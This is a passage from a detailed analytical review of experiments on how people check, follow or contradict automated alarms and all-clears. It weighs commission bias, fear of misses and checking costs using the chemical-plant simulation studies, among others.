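Norm theory fits the asymmetry only if operators consider following the alarm normal, and it is unclear whether they do when nine alarms in ten are false. The simulation's instructions made following normal, since a red light meant "rework". But the right response to most red lights was to leave the container alone, and a student who had learned this over 100 practice cases might well have come to see ignoring the light as routine. In that case, norm theory gives no reason to fear ignoring an alarm that is right only 10% of the time. The asymmetry therefore can't count as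 support for the theory until someone asks operators which response they consider normal, as Bar-Eli and colleagues asked their goalkeepers.

The regret people feel after a bad outcome can explain why students checked beforehand only if the students anticipated it. Yet the buzzer was silent during the scored blocks, so a student who ignored a real alarm got no signal that it had been real. Regret and blame also do not always go together, so an explanation of checking based on bad feelings has to specify which feeling is involved. In the stories about John and the witness, Jamison and colleagues found that people considered harm by action more immoral but attributed somewhat more regret to the person who had done nothing.

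### Acting is not the same as following

The phrase "actively respond to the aid in the expected way" combines a bias towards acting with a bias towards following the cue. Following an alarm means acting, so the two coincide, but following an all-clear means doing nothing. After an all-clear, someone biased towards acting will be uneasy doing nothing, while someone biased towards following will be content to do nothing and will want to look at the raw data before intervening. Norm theory, with following as the norm, supports a bias towards following, not acting. So although Manzey and colleagues introduced commission bias by way of action bias, the general claim they and Günzler went on to test is about following.

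A bias towards acting is much harder to separate from fear of a miss. In the simulation, students could miss a bad container only by doing nothing and could intervene unnecessarily only by acting, so the two explanations make the same predictions about checking, both for alarms and for all-clears. An experimenter could separate them by reversing the controls, so that no container moves on until the operator releases it and an alarm means "hold". The operator would then miss a bad container by releasing it. People who fear misses should check as before, but people who prefer acting should become less worried about releasing a container than about holding it.

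### Costs, competing cues and practice

The remaining explanation is that people check when a check is worth the time, which requires no special feeling about either error. Manzey and colleagues began from roughly this assumption when they predicted equal checking at 0.1 and 0.9. The prediction failed, but they had assumed that the two groups differed only in their alarms, when the groups also did different jobs.

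One difference between the groups was the number of alarms. Out of 100 containers, students with a PPV of 0.1 saw about 42 alarms, and those with a PPV of 0.9 saw about 72. At eight seconds a check, checking every alarm would take under six minutes at a PPV of 0.1 and almost ten at 0.9, in blocks that lasted about 13 minutes in the version without checks. Students who were told that alarms and orders had equal priority, and took this to mean spending roughly half their time on each, could check every alarm at a PPV of 0.1 but not at 0.9.

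The green lights mattered too, because the NPV fell as the PPV rose. At a PPV of 0.9, 59% of green lights were wrong, so a student with limited time should have used it to check those and followed the red lights. At a PPV of 0.1, about 2% of green lights were wrong, so nothing was more useful to check than the alarms. This explanation also fits the shape of the results. The NPV falls most steeply between the last two of the five groups, from 0.72 to 0.41, which is where students in experiment 2 began to check alarms less. The number of alarms rises fairly steadily across the groups, which would suggest a gradual decline in checking instead.

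The time needed to respond, however, counts against this explanation. A student who would otherwise follow an alarm has to click anyway, so a check adds less than its full eight seconds, whereas a student who would otherwise ignore the alarm loses all eight. Checking therefore added slightly more time per alarm for the students who checked more. The explanation also doesn't easily account for experiment 3, where a longer check barely changed the pattern, although the third task in experiment 4 changed it a great deal.

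Finally, students may not have had enough practice to learn how many orders they lost by checking. They had no orders to fill during the practice block of 100 containers, so checking could not reduce the number they filled. In the scored blocks, students who checked an alarm always found out whether it was real, but those who ignored it without checking learned nothing about whether that was a good policy. A habit of checking could last a long time under these conditions. Manzey and colleagues guarded against mistaken beliefs about the alarms by combining practice with the true figures, because people may treat a probability differently if they only experience it or only read about it. But students who knew that 90% of alarms were false might still not have known how many orders they could have filled instead of checking. If this explanation is right, the asymmetry should shrink as people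 gain experience. It did not shrink over the two blocks of experiment 2, though two blocks may have been too few.

### Where the predictions differ

Researchers can use all-clears to separate the explanations. If an all-clear has an NPV of 0.9, doing nothing follows the cue and has a 10% chance of leading to a miss. If the NPV is 0.1, the better response without checking is to intervene, which contradicts the cue and has a 10% chance of being unnecessary. Few designers would build a system with such a low NPV, and in the simulation the NPV never fell below 0.41, but an experimenter could easily create one.

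The table's predictions assume that errors are equally likely and equally penalized. "More" and "less" compare the rows within a column. The costs column also assumes that the number of cues, the effort of each response and the amount of practice are equal; if they aren't, people should check more wherever checking takes the least effort. More than one explanation can be true. If people both fear misses and dislike contradicting an aid, they should check most before ignoring an alarm and least before following one, with all-clears somewhere in between.

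| Unchecked response | Possible error | Fear of a miss | Commission bias | Costs and learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue: act on an alarm (PPV 0.9) | False alarm | Less checking | Less checking | Equal checking |
| Contradict the cue: ignore an alarm (PPV 0.1) | Miss | More checking | More checking | Equal checking |
| Follow the cue: do nothing after an all-clear (NPV 0.9) | Miss | More checking | Less checking | Equal checking |
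| Contradict the cue: intervene after an all-clear (NPV 0.1) | False alarm | Less checking | More checking | Equal checking |

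## Does the asymmetry disappear when little is at stake?

Besides using all-clears, researchers can separate the explanations by making a miss less harmful. If people check doubtful alarms because they fear missing something dangerous, they should check fewer of them when a miss would do little harm, but if they check because they dislike contradicting an automated aid, they should check just as many.

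Two experiments have tested this. Günzler and Manzey still found the asymmetry in a low-risk task, while Wiczorek and Meyer found that an asymmetry disappeared when they gave participants a less serious cover story for the same task. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two pairs of researchers use "asymmetry" to mean different things.

### An assistant instead of an alarm

Günzler and Manzey had participants do several tasks at once in a computer simulation. One was a low-risk monitoring task with help from an automated aid that the researchers neutrally called an "assistant system". The aid's cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% for the other, so both groups faced the same uncertainty.

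The group whose cues were mostly wrong put a lot of effort into reducing their uncertainty, unlike the group whose cues were mostly right. Günzler and Manzey compared this with an earlier study that used a riskier task and an "alarm system", a description that fits the chemical plant experiments. The pattern of checking was almost identical, which they took as support for their claim that commission bias is general.

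The result counts against the simplest version of the fear explanation, in which students checked because a story about a chemical plant had made misses sound dangerous. People evidently check cues that are usually wrong even without such a story, and even when the cues aren't called alarms. The word "alarm" could have affected the earlier result, because most people have learned to take alarms seriously regardless of how accurate they have been.

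### How much the match can show

Manzey and colleagues were more cautious about this result, although Manzey worked on both papers. They cited it as first support for a bias that applies to all decision aids, but wanted more research before anyone made such a "far-reaching" claim.

One reason for caution is that the comparison between high and low risk uses two separate studies. Participants were not randomly assigned to the riskier or the safer task, so any other difference between the studies could have hidden an effect of risk. Samples also vary. Groups of students in the chemical plant simulation followed equally accurate alarms at quite different rates, so an almost exact match between two studies is partly luck, whatever the true effect of risk.

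A neutral name may also leave people afraid of a miss. If a cue from the assistant meant that something needed doing, ignoring a correct cue was still a miss. People can dislike missing things even when nobody will be hurt. Someone proofreading a menu, for example, may be more annoyed by overlooking a typo than by looking up a word that was already correct.

Even a large drop in fear could leave the pattern unchanged. The student in the earlier example counts an unnecessary intervention as a loss of 1 and a check as a loss of 0.15. Following a 90% cue without checking has an expected loss of 0.1, so the student never checks those cues. Ignoring a 10% cue without checking has an expected loss of 0.1 times the loss from a miss, which exceeds 0.15 if a miss counts as a loss of more than 1.5. The student will therefore check every 10% cue whether a miss counts as 3 in a dangerous plant or 1.6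 in a harmless task.

Real groups contain people with different thresholds, so a large drop in fear should push some of them below theirs and lower the average. The close match suggests that this happened little, if at all. Either fear of a miss played little part in both studies, or the low-risk task did not make people much less afraid of one. Commission bias predicts the match, whereas fear can explain it only if the low-risk task failed to reduce that fear much, so the result somewhat favours commission bias.

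Finding the same pattern at different levels of risk doesn't favour commission bias over the incentives and learning built into the task, because neither explanation has to depend on the story. In the chemical plant, students with 10% alarms also had fewer alarms to deal with and more trustworthy green lights. If the two groups with the assistant differed in the same ways, they would have had the same practical reasons to check at different rates, and the pattern would appear at any level of risk without any bias.

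*Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) provides a different kind of evidence that people lean towards the cue. It uses a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running tally of noisy evidence that stops when it reaches one of two limits. It found that people needed less evidence to agree with the alarm system than to disagree with it. They also accumulated evidence faster when the system's recommendation was correct.

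Checking less before following a cue than before contradicting it looks like a bias, but it is also sensible when the system is usually right. The cue is itself evidence, so someone who agrees with it needs less additional evidence. The asymmetry would be harder to defend if people still needed less evidence to agree than to disagree with a system they knew to be wrong nine times in ten.

### Cancer screening or tissue sorting

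Wiczorek and Meyer varied the risk within a single experiment with 72 students from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev and Tel Aviv University. On each trial, a student saw a blurry picture of a three-by-three grid of digits and had to decide whether it contained a 3. A colored bar and a written message below the picture showed the aid's output. The picture vanished after one second. The student could then click one of two decision buttons or a "re-check" button, which brought the picture back for three more seconds.

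Students gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost 10 for a wrong one, regardless of the type of error. Each re-check deducted 2 points, and the total determined a bonus payment. Since an error left a student 20 points worse off than a correct answer, a re-check raised the expected score if it cut the chance of an error by more than 10 percentage points.

Part of the design was to vary the story given to students. In the high-risk version, they screened for cancer with an alarm system that showed red and green bars and the messages "target" and "no target". In the low-risk version, they sorted two types of cells with a decision aid that showed dark blue and light blue bars and the messages "tissue A" and "tissue B". Tissue A meant that the picture contained a 3. The pictures and the points were the same in both versions.

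The students also worked with one of three aids, which left about 12 people for each combination of story and aid. The reported base rate of 0.5 seems to mean that half the pictures contained a 3. On that reading, a block of 80 pictures contained the following cues:

| Aid | PPV | NPV | "Target" cues (wrong) | "No target" cues (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 (8) | 40 (8) |
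| False alarm-prone | 0.6 | 0.8 | 60 (24) | 20 (4) |
| Miss-prone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20 (4) | 60 (24) |

Every predictive value is above 0.5, so a student who could not see the picture would always have done best to follow the cue. The experiment therefore has no equivalent of the 10% alarm, which people do best to contradict. It can show whether a more serious story makes people check more, and which cues they check, but not whether people check more before contradicting an aid than before following it.

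### What the story changed

Students re-checked more often in the cancer version than in the tissue version, F(1,66) = 4.23, p < .05, and more often after "no target" or "tissue B" than after "target" or "tissue A", F(1,66) = 16.75, p < .001. (F compares the variation linked to a factor with the leftover variation, so a larger F is stronger evidence of an effect.) By Wiczorek and Meyer's measure of effect size, the type of cue accounted for about 20% of the relevant variation and the story for about 6%. The percentages are not quite comparable because each student saw both types of cue but only one story, which makes an effect of the cue easier to detect.

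The effect of the story depended on the aid, F(2,66) = 3.14, p < .05. Students with the false alarm-prone aid re-checked the most in the cancer version and the least in the tissue version. Students with the other two aids re-checked at a middling level in both. Wiczorek and Meyer write in their abstract that higher risk led to more re-checks with all the systems, but in their results they report a difference only for the false alarm-prone one. The evidence for this interaction is also weak, since the F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0498.

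Telling students that they were screening for cancer also increased re-checks of "no target" cues more than re-checks of "target" cues. The paper reports this interaction as F(2,66) = 5.26, p < .05, with an effect size of .07. An interaction between two stories and two cue types has only one degree of freedom. The effect size also matches F(1,66), so the 2 is probably a misprint, though the result is significant either way.

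Some of the averages for particular aids came out as Wiczorek and Meyer had predicted, and others did not:

| Aid | Predicted | Cancer version | Tissue version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Both cues equally | "No target" more | "Tissue B" more |
| Miss-prone | "No target" more | "No target" more | "Tissue B" more |
| False alarm-prone | Cancer: both often. Tissue: "tissue A" more | Both often | Both seldom, about equally |

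The difference in "risk" between the two versions combined changes to the disease, the colors, the messages and the name of the aid, any of which might have made students more careful. Red and green bars, for example, may suggest danger without any mention of cancer. Wiczorek and Meyer made these changes together on purpose, following a theory that people's sense of risk depends on both the source of the risk and the situation. They report no ratings of how risky the students found either version.

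Participants lost 10 points for missing a 3 whether it stood for a tumour or a type of cell, and no real patient depended on the result. The framing effect therefore shows what people do when a miss merely sounds worse, and it might be much larger if a miss really were worse.

### The extra checks after "no target"

The neutral aid gives the most informative comparison. Its two cues were equally accurate and, on the reading above, equally frequent. Both kinds of error were penalized equally, and so were all re-checks. Students nevertheless re-checked "no target" more often than "target" under both stories.

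Commission bias does not predict this. Accepting either cue means following the aid with a 20% risk of error, so a student who minds only contradicting the aid should check both equally. A preference for action can't easily explain it either, because every picture required a click on one of two buttons, and accepting "no target" took as much action as accepting "target". In the chemical plant, by contrast, students missed a bad container by doing nothing.

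Fear of a miss explains the result directly, because accepting a wrong "no target" cue means missing a 3, while accepting a wrong "target" cue means reporting one that isn't there. Wiczorek and Meyer favour this explanation, as part of their view that people demand more of an all-clear than of an alarm. It also fits the interaction between story and cue, because if missing a tumour seems worse than mislabelling a cell, a more serious story should add the most checks where a miss is possible.

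On that reading, the neutral aid should have produced equal checking in the tissue version, where the labels treated the two options as equals, but the difference remained. Wiczorek and Meyer think this was because of their pictures. Renaming the categories had removed the cancer from this low-risk version, but one type of picture still contained a 3 and the other didn't, so students were still searching for something they could miss.

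Students' uncertainty in the search could also explain the asymmetry, without any role for fear. A student who spots the 3 within a second knows the answer, but one who doesn't spot it may have a picture without a 3 or may not have looked in the right corner. The students who most needed a second look were therefore those who had found nothing, and the aid had usually told them "no target". They would have re-checked these cues more often even if they minded both errors equally. A more serious story would then add more re-checks after "no target" simply because students were least sure there.

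A better test would use two categories that are equally easy to see. If every picture contained either a 3 or a 7, the student would always have something to find. Wiczorek and Meyer recommend repeating the risk comparison with pictures that suit a sorting task. If people then checked one cue more than the other only when an error in that cue meant overlooking a tumour, fear of a miss would be a much better explanation than it is now.

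The students practised on 80 pictures without the aid, so they did not get the long introduction to its errors that students in the chemical plant had. They may not have realised that the neutral aid's two cues were equally accurate. Its misses may have been easier to notice than its false alarms, because a student who has clearly seen a 3 knows at once that "no target" is wrong, while a student who sees no 3 can't be sure that "target" is wrong. That would have given students a reason to doubt "no target" more than "target".

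### Two meanings of "asymmetry"

For Günzler and Manzey, the asymmetry lies between following a cue and contradicting one at the same risk of error.

Wiczorek and Meyer use "asymmetry" to mean that false alarms affect how people treat both cues, while misses affect only one. Earlier studies of this effect gave people no way to re-check, and Wiczorek and Meyer wanted to know whether it would also appear in re-checking. If it did, a low PPV should lead to more re-checks after both cues, and a low NPV to more re-checks only after "no target". When they report that the asymmetry disappeared at low risk, they mean that students with the false alarm-prone aid no longer re-checked both cues often. This result doesn't show whether students would have checked an alarm with a 10% PPV more than one with a 90% PPV.

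The evidence for even this disappearance is weaker than it seems. Showing that the asymmetry depends on risk would require the pattern across aids and cues to differ between the two stories, but this three-way interaction was not significant. The interaction between aid and cue was not significant either, so the experiment did not establish that the three aids led students to divide their re-checks differently between the two cues. With about 12 people in each group, it could easily have missed a real difference.

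Two opposing tendencies could explain the result for the false alarm-prone aid, even if doubt about one cue did not spread to the other. The aid's "target" cues were less accurate than its "no target" cues, which should have led students to re-check "target" more. But students with the neutral aid re-checked "no target" more, even though both cues were equally accurate. If the two tendencies were about equally strong, they would cancel out and students would re-check both cues at similar rates, as they did under both stories. The story would then have changed only how often students re-checked overall.

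On this view, the two experiments are mostly compatible. The seriousness of the story can change how much people check without creating or removing the difference between cues. In the tissue version, students with the neutral and miss-prone aids still re-checked one cue more than the other. Averaged over all three aids, the difference was smaller than in the cancer version, so risk also had some effect on it.

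Günzler and Manzey's results still conflict with Wiczorek and Meyer's on one point. In Wiczorek and Meyer's data, the story affected only the students whose aid gave many false alarms. The cues in Günzler and Manzey's 10% group were wrong 90% of the time, a far more extreme case, so that group should have been especially sensitive to risk. Yet its checking was almost the same as in the riskier study.

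Moving from the chemical plant to a harmless monitoring task in that comparison may have lowered the perceived risk only a little, because a container of chemicals with the wrong molecular weight is not frightening in the way cancer is, even in a plant with a red warning light. The effect of the story in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment may also have been a fluke, since the interaction only narrowly reached significance. An experiment could test these explanations by randomly assigning people to a frightening or a harmless story, giving them cues that were right 10% or 90% of the time, and asking how bad each error would feel.

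## What people do when the system says all is well

How people respond to all-clears can distinguish fear of a miss from a preference for following cues, because someone who accepts a wrong all-clear has followed the aid and missed a real problem. Manzey and colleagues focused mainly on alarms in their chemical plant experiments, but they also collected plenty of evidence on all-clears by logging what students did after each green light.

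### Green lights without raw data

In experiment 1, where nobody could check, students almost always accepted a green light. All 35 students in the three groups with the highest NPVs (0.98, 0.93 and 0.86) let at least 90% of the containers with a green light pass. Some students in the 0.72 and 0.41 groups reworked some of these containers, but the average share reworked was clearly higher than in the other groups only at 0.41.

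When only 41% of green lights were correct (an NPV of 0.41), students would have been right more often if they had reworked every container that got one, but only two of the ten did so almost every time. Students were more willing to contradict red lights of similar quality. When 30% or 50% of red lights were correct (PPVs of 0.3 and 0.5), nine of 23 students ignored nearly all of them, although doing so did not improve their accuracy at 50%.

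People who fear misses should overrule a doubtful green light sooner than a doubtful red one, but the students did the opposite. The numbers are too small to prove much, though, and overruling a green light took more work, because a student had to stop the arithmetic and click, but could ignore an alarm by carrying on.

### Green lights with raw data

The check button in experiment 2 made students much more sensitive to small differences in the NPV. They checked almost none of their green lights at an NPV of 0.98 but about 40% at 0.93. The same difference in NPV had no visible effect on behavior in experiment 1. Manzey and colleagues conclude that even a few misses can weaken reliance, perhaps more than false alarms weaken compliance.

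Checking did not rise steadily as the green lights became less reliable. Students relied on them significantly more at an NPV of 0.86 than at 0.72, but the difference between 0.93 and 0.72 fell just short of significance. Since the groups were the same size, the 0.86 group must have relied on its green lights slightly more than the 0.93 group did, although its green lights were wrong twice as often. The 0.86 group therefore also checked no more than about 40% of them.

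Almost nobody in experiment 2 reworked a container with a green light without checking it first, even when green lights were correct only 41% of the time (an NPV of 0.41). Students either looked at the raw data or let the container go.

The longer check in experiment 3 reduced checking of green lights more clearly than checking of alarms. The change of experiment accounted for about 8.5% of the relevant variation in checks of green lights and 3.4% in checks of alarms, by the researchers' measure of effect size. In experiment 3, two of the 12 students in the 0.41 group reworked more than 90% of their green-light containers without checking them.

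In experiment 4, students with the third task checked only about 9% of green lights when the NPV was 0.93 and about 30% when it was 0.72. Again, almost nobody reworked a green-light container without checking it. Even when the NPV was 0.41, so that a green-light container was more likely to be bad than good, busy students who skipped the check let the container pass. This is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of misses, because students who feared missing a bad container and had no time to check could have reworked it.

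### Three of the four cells

Experiment 2 provides results for three of the four combinations of cue (alarm or all-clear) and response (following or contradicting). Manzey and colleagues analysed red and green lights separately and did not compare the two, so the comparison made here has not been tested for significance. The figures for alarms are bounds calculated from the accuracy scores and the most common responses.

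| Unchecked response | Cue | Risk of error | Share of cues checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow: rework | Red light, PPV 0.9 | 10%, false alarm | Less than half |
| Contradict: do nothing | Red light, PPV 0.1 | 10%, miss | At least about 80% |
| Follow: do nothing | Green light, NPV 0.93 | 7%, miss | About 40% |
| Contradict: rework | Green light, NPV 0.1 | 10%, false alarm | Not tested |

The two middle rows are the most informative because they differ mainly in whether the student followed the light. A student who ignores a red light and a student who accepts a green light both do nothing. If they are wrong, both let a bad container through and lose two points, and a check would take either of them eight seconds. Students checked about twice as often before going against the light as before following it.

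Fear of a miss can't easily explain this by itself, because it should apply equally to both. A bias towards acting can't easily explain it either, since neither student acts. A reluctance to contradict the cue explains it.

The risks in the two rows differ slightly, which can matter if people check only above some threshold. The student in the earlier example counted a miss as a loss of 2 and a check as a loss of 0.15. This student would accept a green light with a 7% risk of a miss (an expected loss of 0.14) but check a red light with a 10% risk (0.2), so fear alone would explain the difference in checking. But the same student should also check every green light at an NPV of 0.86, where the risk is 14% and the expected loss 0.28, and the students in that group checked no more than about 40% of them. The red light's 10% risk lies between the green-light risks of 7% and 14%, which both led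 to much less checking.

Experiment 4 allows a second comparison, at a higher risk of a miss. Ignoring an alarm with a PPV of 0.3 carries a 30% risk, and accepting a green light with an NPV of 0.72 carries a 28% risk. Students checked about 30% of the green lights. Checking was their most common response to the alarms, and they rarely ignored them, so they must have checked roughly half or more. They again checked alarms more than green lights, but the difference could be much smaller than in the first comparison.

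### Other reasons for the gap

These comparisons match one group of students' red lights with another group's green lights, and the groups had different jobs. The students whose green lights were right 93% of the time (an NPV of 0.93) had red lights that were right only 30% of the time (a PPV of 0.3). Out of 100 containers, they saw about 47 red lights and 53 green ones. They checked at least 83% of the red lights, which took about five minutes, before they spent any time on green ones.

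Limited time could explain the results for alarms, and it could also explain those for green lights if students checked the more doubtful light first and used any time left to check the other. Students earned the same number of points for an order however many checks they had already made, so this explanation applies only if they rationed their checking time instead of deciding separately whether each check was worthwhile.

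This objection applies less to the second comparison. In the group with an NPV of 0.72, the PPV was 0.7, so green lights were about as doubtful as red ones and were not a lower priority for checking. But these students also had to divide their time among twice as many doubtful cues, so the objection still partly applies.

Green lights were also easier to miss than red ones, because a red light came with a message on an alarm display and interrupted the student, whereas a green light meant that nothing had happened. Students busy with arithmetic may never have noticed some of the 60% of green lights they left unchecked at an NPV of 0.93. The average of 40% checked also doesn't show whether all 16 students checked some of their green lights or six or seven students checked nearly all of theirs.

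The green-light results are evidence that fear of misses isn't the whole explanation. They are weaker evidence for commission bias, because limited time and the attention a red light attracts could produce much the same pattern. Fear of misses may still play some part, and could explain why students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment re-checked a "no target" cue more often than an equally accurate "target" cue.

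### Do false alarms make people doubt the silence too?

The students whose system had an NPV of 0.93 had also seen many false alarms, which might have made them distrust the whole system, including its green lights. Researchers have argued for years about whether this happens or whether compliance and reliance are independent, so that false alarms affect only compliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place. The students also had to watch a gauge and work out by mental arithmetic whether its reading was still in the safe range. Three of the four groups had an aid that announced failures aloud, and each group with an unreliable aid knew which kind of error to expect:

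| Aid | Real failures announced | False alarms | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False alarm-prone | 40 of 40 | 32 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Miss-prone | 8 of 40 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |

Students with the false alarm-prone aid could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alarm, because this aid never missed a failure. Yet their tracking was much worse than that of students with the perfect aid, even on trials with no failure and no alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students were watching the gauge anyway, and that false alarms had therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance.

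Misses did not slow students' responses to true alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as quickly as those with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds, presumably because they read the gauge first.

The students could check the gauge at any time, but the researchers had to infer when they did from joystick errors and response times. Students who looked at the gauge during a silence did not necessarily doubt the silence. They knew that almost half of their alarms would be false and that they would have to read a difficult gauge after each one, so they may have watched it to be ready. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that the students were slower after alarms, not faster. They also suggest that the number of alarms was distracting, or that false alarms are easier to notice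 than misses and so do more damage to trust in general.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Günzler tried to rule out that last explanation, which Rice and McCarley had proposed. Sixty students searched blurry pictures for a 3. They saw a red or green cue before each picture and learned after each answer whether they had been right, so misses should have been as easy to notice as false alarms. The students also did some blocks without cues. The researchers measured reliance as the change from these blocks in how readily a student reported a 3 after a green cue, and compliance as the change after a red cue.

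In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time and so deserved equal weight, but red cues were right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. Students with the better red cues relied on the green cues, while students with the worse red cues treated a green cue much as if they had seen no cue. In the other two groups, the researchers varied the accuracy of green cues (the NPV) between 75% and 95% and found no effect on how students treated red cues. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to wrong red cues than to wrong green ones, even when both are equally visible, or that fear of misses makes reliance on green cues easier to weaken than compliance with red ones.

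A later experiment did not find the asymmetry. In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) had people screen simulated baggage with an aid prone either to misses or to false alarms. People correctly reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, but neither speed nor accuracy showed that one kind of error did more harm overall. According to Bartlett's thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, the aid was right 95% of the time. Its errors were therefore much rarer than in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, and may have been too rare to damage trust.

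Manzey and colleagues also found no sign that false alarms made people rely less on green lights, but their design could have hidden such an effect, because the groups whose alarms were most often false also had the most accurate green lights. Still, the students in experiment 2 whose alarms were 90% false checked practically none of their green lights. Any general distrust of the system must have been too weak to make them check a green light that they knew was right 98% of the time.

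Little of this dispute is about checking. In the picture search by Wiczorek and colleagues, each picture vanished after two seconds and students could not look again. Dixon and colleagues let students look at the raw data but did not record whether they did. Only the chemical plant experiments and Wiczorek and Meyer's study counted checks of both kinds of cue.

If false alarms do make people doubt all-clears, the case against fear of misses as an explanation gets slightly stronger. Some of the students' checks of green lights at an NPV of 0.93 would be due to the false alarms they had seen. Without those false alarms, they would have checked fewer than 40% of green lights, and the gap in checking between accepting a green light and ignoring a red one would be wider.

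### The experiment that would fill the fourth cell

The lowest NPV in the 2014 experiments was 0.41. A green light that is right only 41% of the time is uncertain enough to be worth checking, whether or not people dislike contradicting the aid. The fourth cell therefore needs a green light that is nearly always wrong, so that only people who dislike contradicting the aid have a strong reason to check before reworking the container.

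An experimenter could fill all four cells with two groups by randomly giving half of the containers a red light and half a green one. In one group, 10% of containers are bad, so the PPV is 0.1 and the NPV is 0.9. Participants who don't check do better to do nothing whichever light they see, with a 10% risk of a miss. In the other group, 90% of containers are bad, so the PPV is 0.9 and the NPV is 0.1. Participants who don't check then do better to rework the container whichever light they see, with a 10% risk of a false alarm.

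Each student would then see red and green lights equally often, with the same risk, the same possible error and the same work to do. Neither light would be more doubtful than the other, so students would have no reason to give one of them priority. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | 10% of containers bad | 90% of containers bad |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a miss | Many checks, equal for both lights | Few checks, equal for both lights |
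| Commission bias | More checks of red lights | More checks of green lights |
| Red lights attract attention | More checks of red lights | More checks of red lights |

The second group matters most because only a reluctance to contradict the cue predicts that people will check green lights more than red ones. However, students who realize the lights are random may stop treating them as advice, and would then have nothing to contradict. Slightly informative lights might avoid this, but the risk would then differ a little between the two colors.

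## Is checking worth its cost?

Manzey and colleagues call the frequent checking of 10% alarms in experiment 2 "over-checking" because it took time students could have spent on orders. But whether students checked too much depends on how much they lost and gained by each check.

### When a check pays

Suppose the raw data always reveal whether an alarm is correct. Let *p* be the PPV, *c* the cost of a check, *m* the loss from a miss and *f* the loss from an unnecessary intervention, with both losses measured against the right decision. Ignoring an alarm without checking has an expected loss of *pm*, and following it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*f*. A check removes the risk of error but always costs *c*. Someone who wants the lowest expected loss should therefore check only if both of these conditions hold:

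*c* < *pm*

*c* < (1 − *p*)*f*

Checking is worthwhile only if it is better than both following the alarm and contradicting it unchecked, because a person who skips the check can still choose the better of those two. If the two errors are equally bad, checking is worthwhile only in a band of PPVs around 0.5. A check that is a quarter as bad as an error is worthwhile at PPVs between 0.25 and 0.75. A check that is more than half as bad as an error is never worthwhile, because even at a PPV of 0.5 a person who guesses is right half the time.

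In experiment 2, a right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so an error left a student four points worse off. The average saving from a check was therefore:

| PPV | Better response without a check | Average saving from a check (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ignore | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | Ignore | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | Either | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | Follow | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | Follow | 0.4 |

### What a check cost

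Manzey and colleagues did not estimate the cost of a single check, so this report makes its own two rough estimates from their published figures.

One estimate uses the time a check took. In experiment 1, where nobody could check, students with PPVs of 0.5 or less filled 74.67 orders per block on average. At 1.5 points each, that is 112 points in about 13 minutes, or 1.15 points every eight seconds. If a check took eight seconds away from ordering, it cost 1.15 points. Checking would then have barely paid at PPVs of 0.3 and 0.7, and at 0.1 it would have cost nearly three times what it saved. It made sense to check a 10% alarm only for students who felt that a miss was nearly three times as bad as its penalty. (The paper also gives a pace of about six containers a minute, at which a block would last almost 17 minutes. A check would then cost about 0.9 points, which is still too much at 0.1.)

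The other estimate uses the orders that students actually lost. In experiment 2, students with the same three PPVs filled 60.51 orders per block, about 14 fewer than in experiment 1, which is a loss of 21 points. Their checking rates suggest that they made perhaps 55 checks per block, including checks of green lights, so they lost about 0.4 points per check. Checking a 10% alarm would then have gained as many points as it lost. The number of checks is uncertain, but the loss per check would still be only about 0.5 points with 40 checks and 0.3 with 70.

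The estimates differ because students lost far fewer orders than the time they spent on checks would suggest. Fifty-five checks of eight seconds each take more than seven minutes, over half the block. At the pace of experiment 1, students would have lost 42 orders in that time, but they lost only 14.

Students in experiment 1 filled only about one order every ten seconds. Those in experiment 2 may have worked faster between checks, since they were different people and could earn a larger bonus. Manzey and colleagues do not report whether containers kept arriving while a student had a check open. If containers stopped arriving, each check made the block longer and took little or no time away from orders.

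Experiment 3 suggests that the lower estimate is closer. A full check took six seconds longer there, yet students filled 58.98 orders on average, compared with 58.78 in the first block of experiment 2. They checked somewhat less, but even with a fifth fewer checks, they would have spent almost three more minutes checking, enough time to fill about 17 orders at the pace of experiment 1. They don't seem to have lost those orders. Neither estimate includes the effort of checking, though, and students may have disliked the extra clicks whether or not the clicks affected their score.

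### Whether students over-checked

If each check took 0.4 points off a student's score, students whose alarms were correct 10% of the time lost nothing overall by checking them. They would have been right on 90% of alarms if they had ignored every one, and they were right on 98%. This improvement was worth about 13 points, or nine orders, per block of 42 alarms.

If each check took away 1.15 points, checking all 42 alarms would have lowered a student's score by about 32 points. A student who made every decision correctly and filled 60 orders would have earned 290 points, so the loss would have been noticeable but not disastrous. It is therefore uncertain whether students checked too much. To find out, someone would have to measure how many orders the same students fill with and without a check button.

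Checking saved 0.4 points at both 0.1 and 0.9, so students with 10% alarms and students with 90% alarms had equal reason to check. If the saving wasn't worth the effort, neither group should have checked. The difference between the groups therefore needs explaining, however much effort a check took.

But the number of points lost per check does affect how strongly students must have preferred to avoid a miss for that preference to explain their behaviour. Near the break-even point, a student has almost no reason to prefer either choice, so one who counted a miss as only 10% worse than an unnecessary rework might check every 10% alarm and follow every 90% one. At 1.15 points per check, a student would have to count a miss as almost three times as bad as an unnecessary rework to do the same. The student in the earlier example, who counted a miss as twice as bad as an unnecessary rework and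 a check as 0.15 times as bad, was in effect losing 0.6 points per check, which is between the two estimates. The asymmetry may therefore show which error students preferred to avoid without showing that the preference was strong.

### The number of alarms

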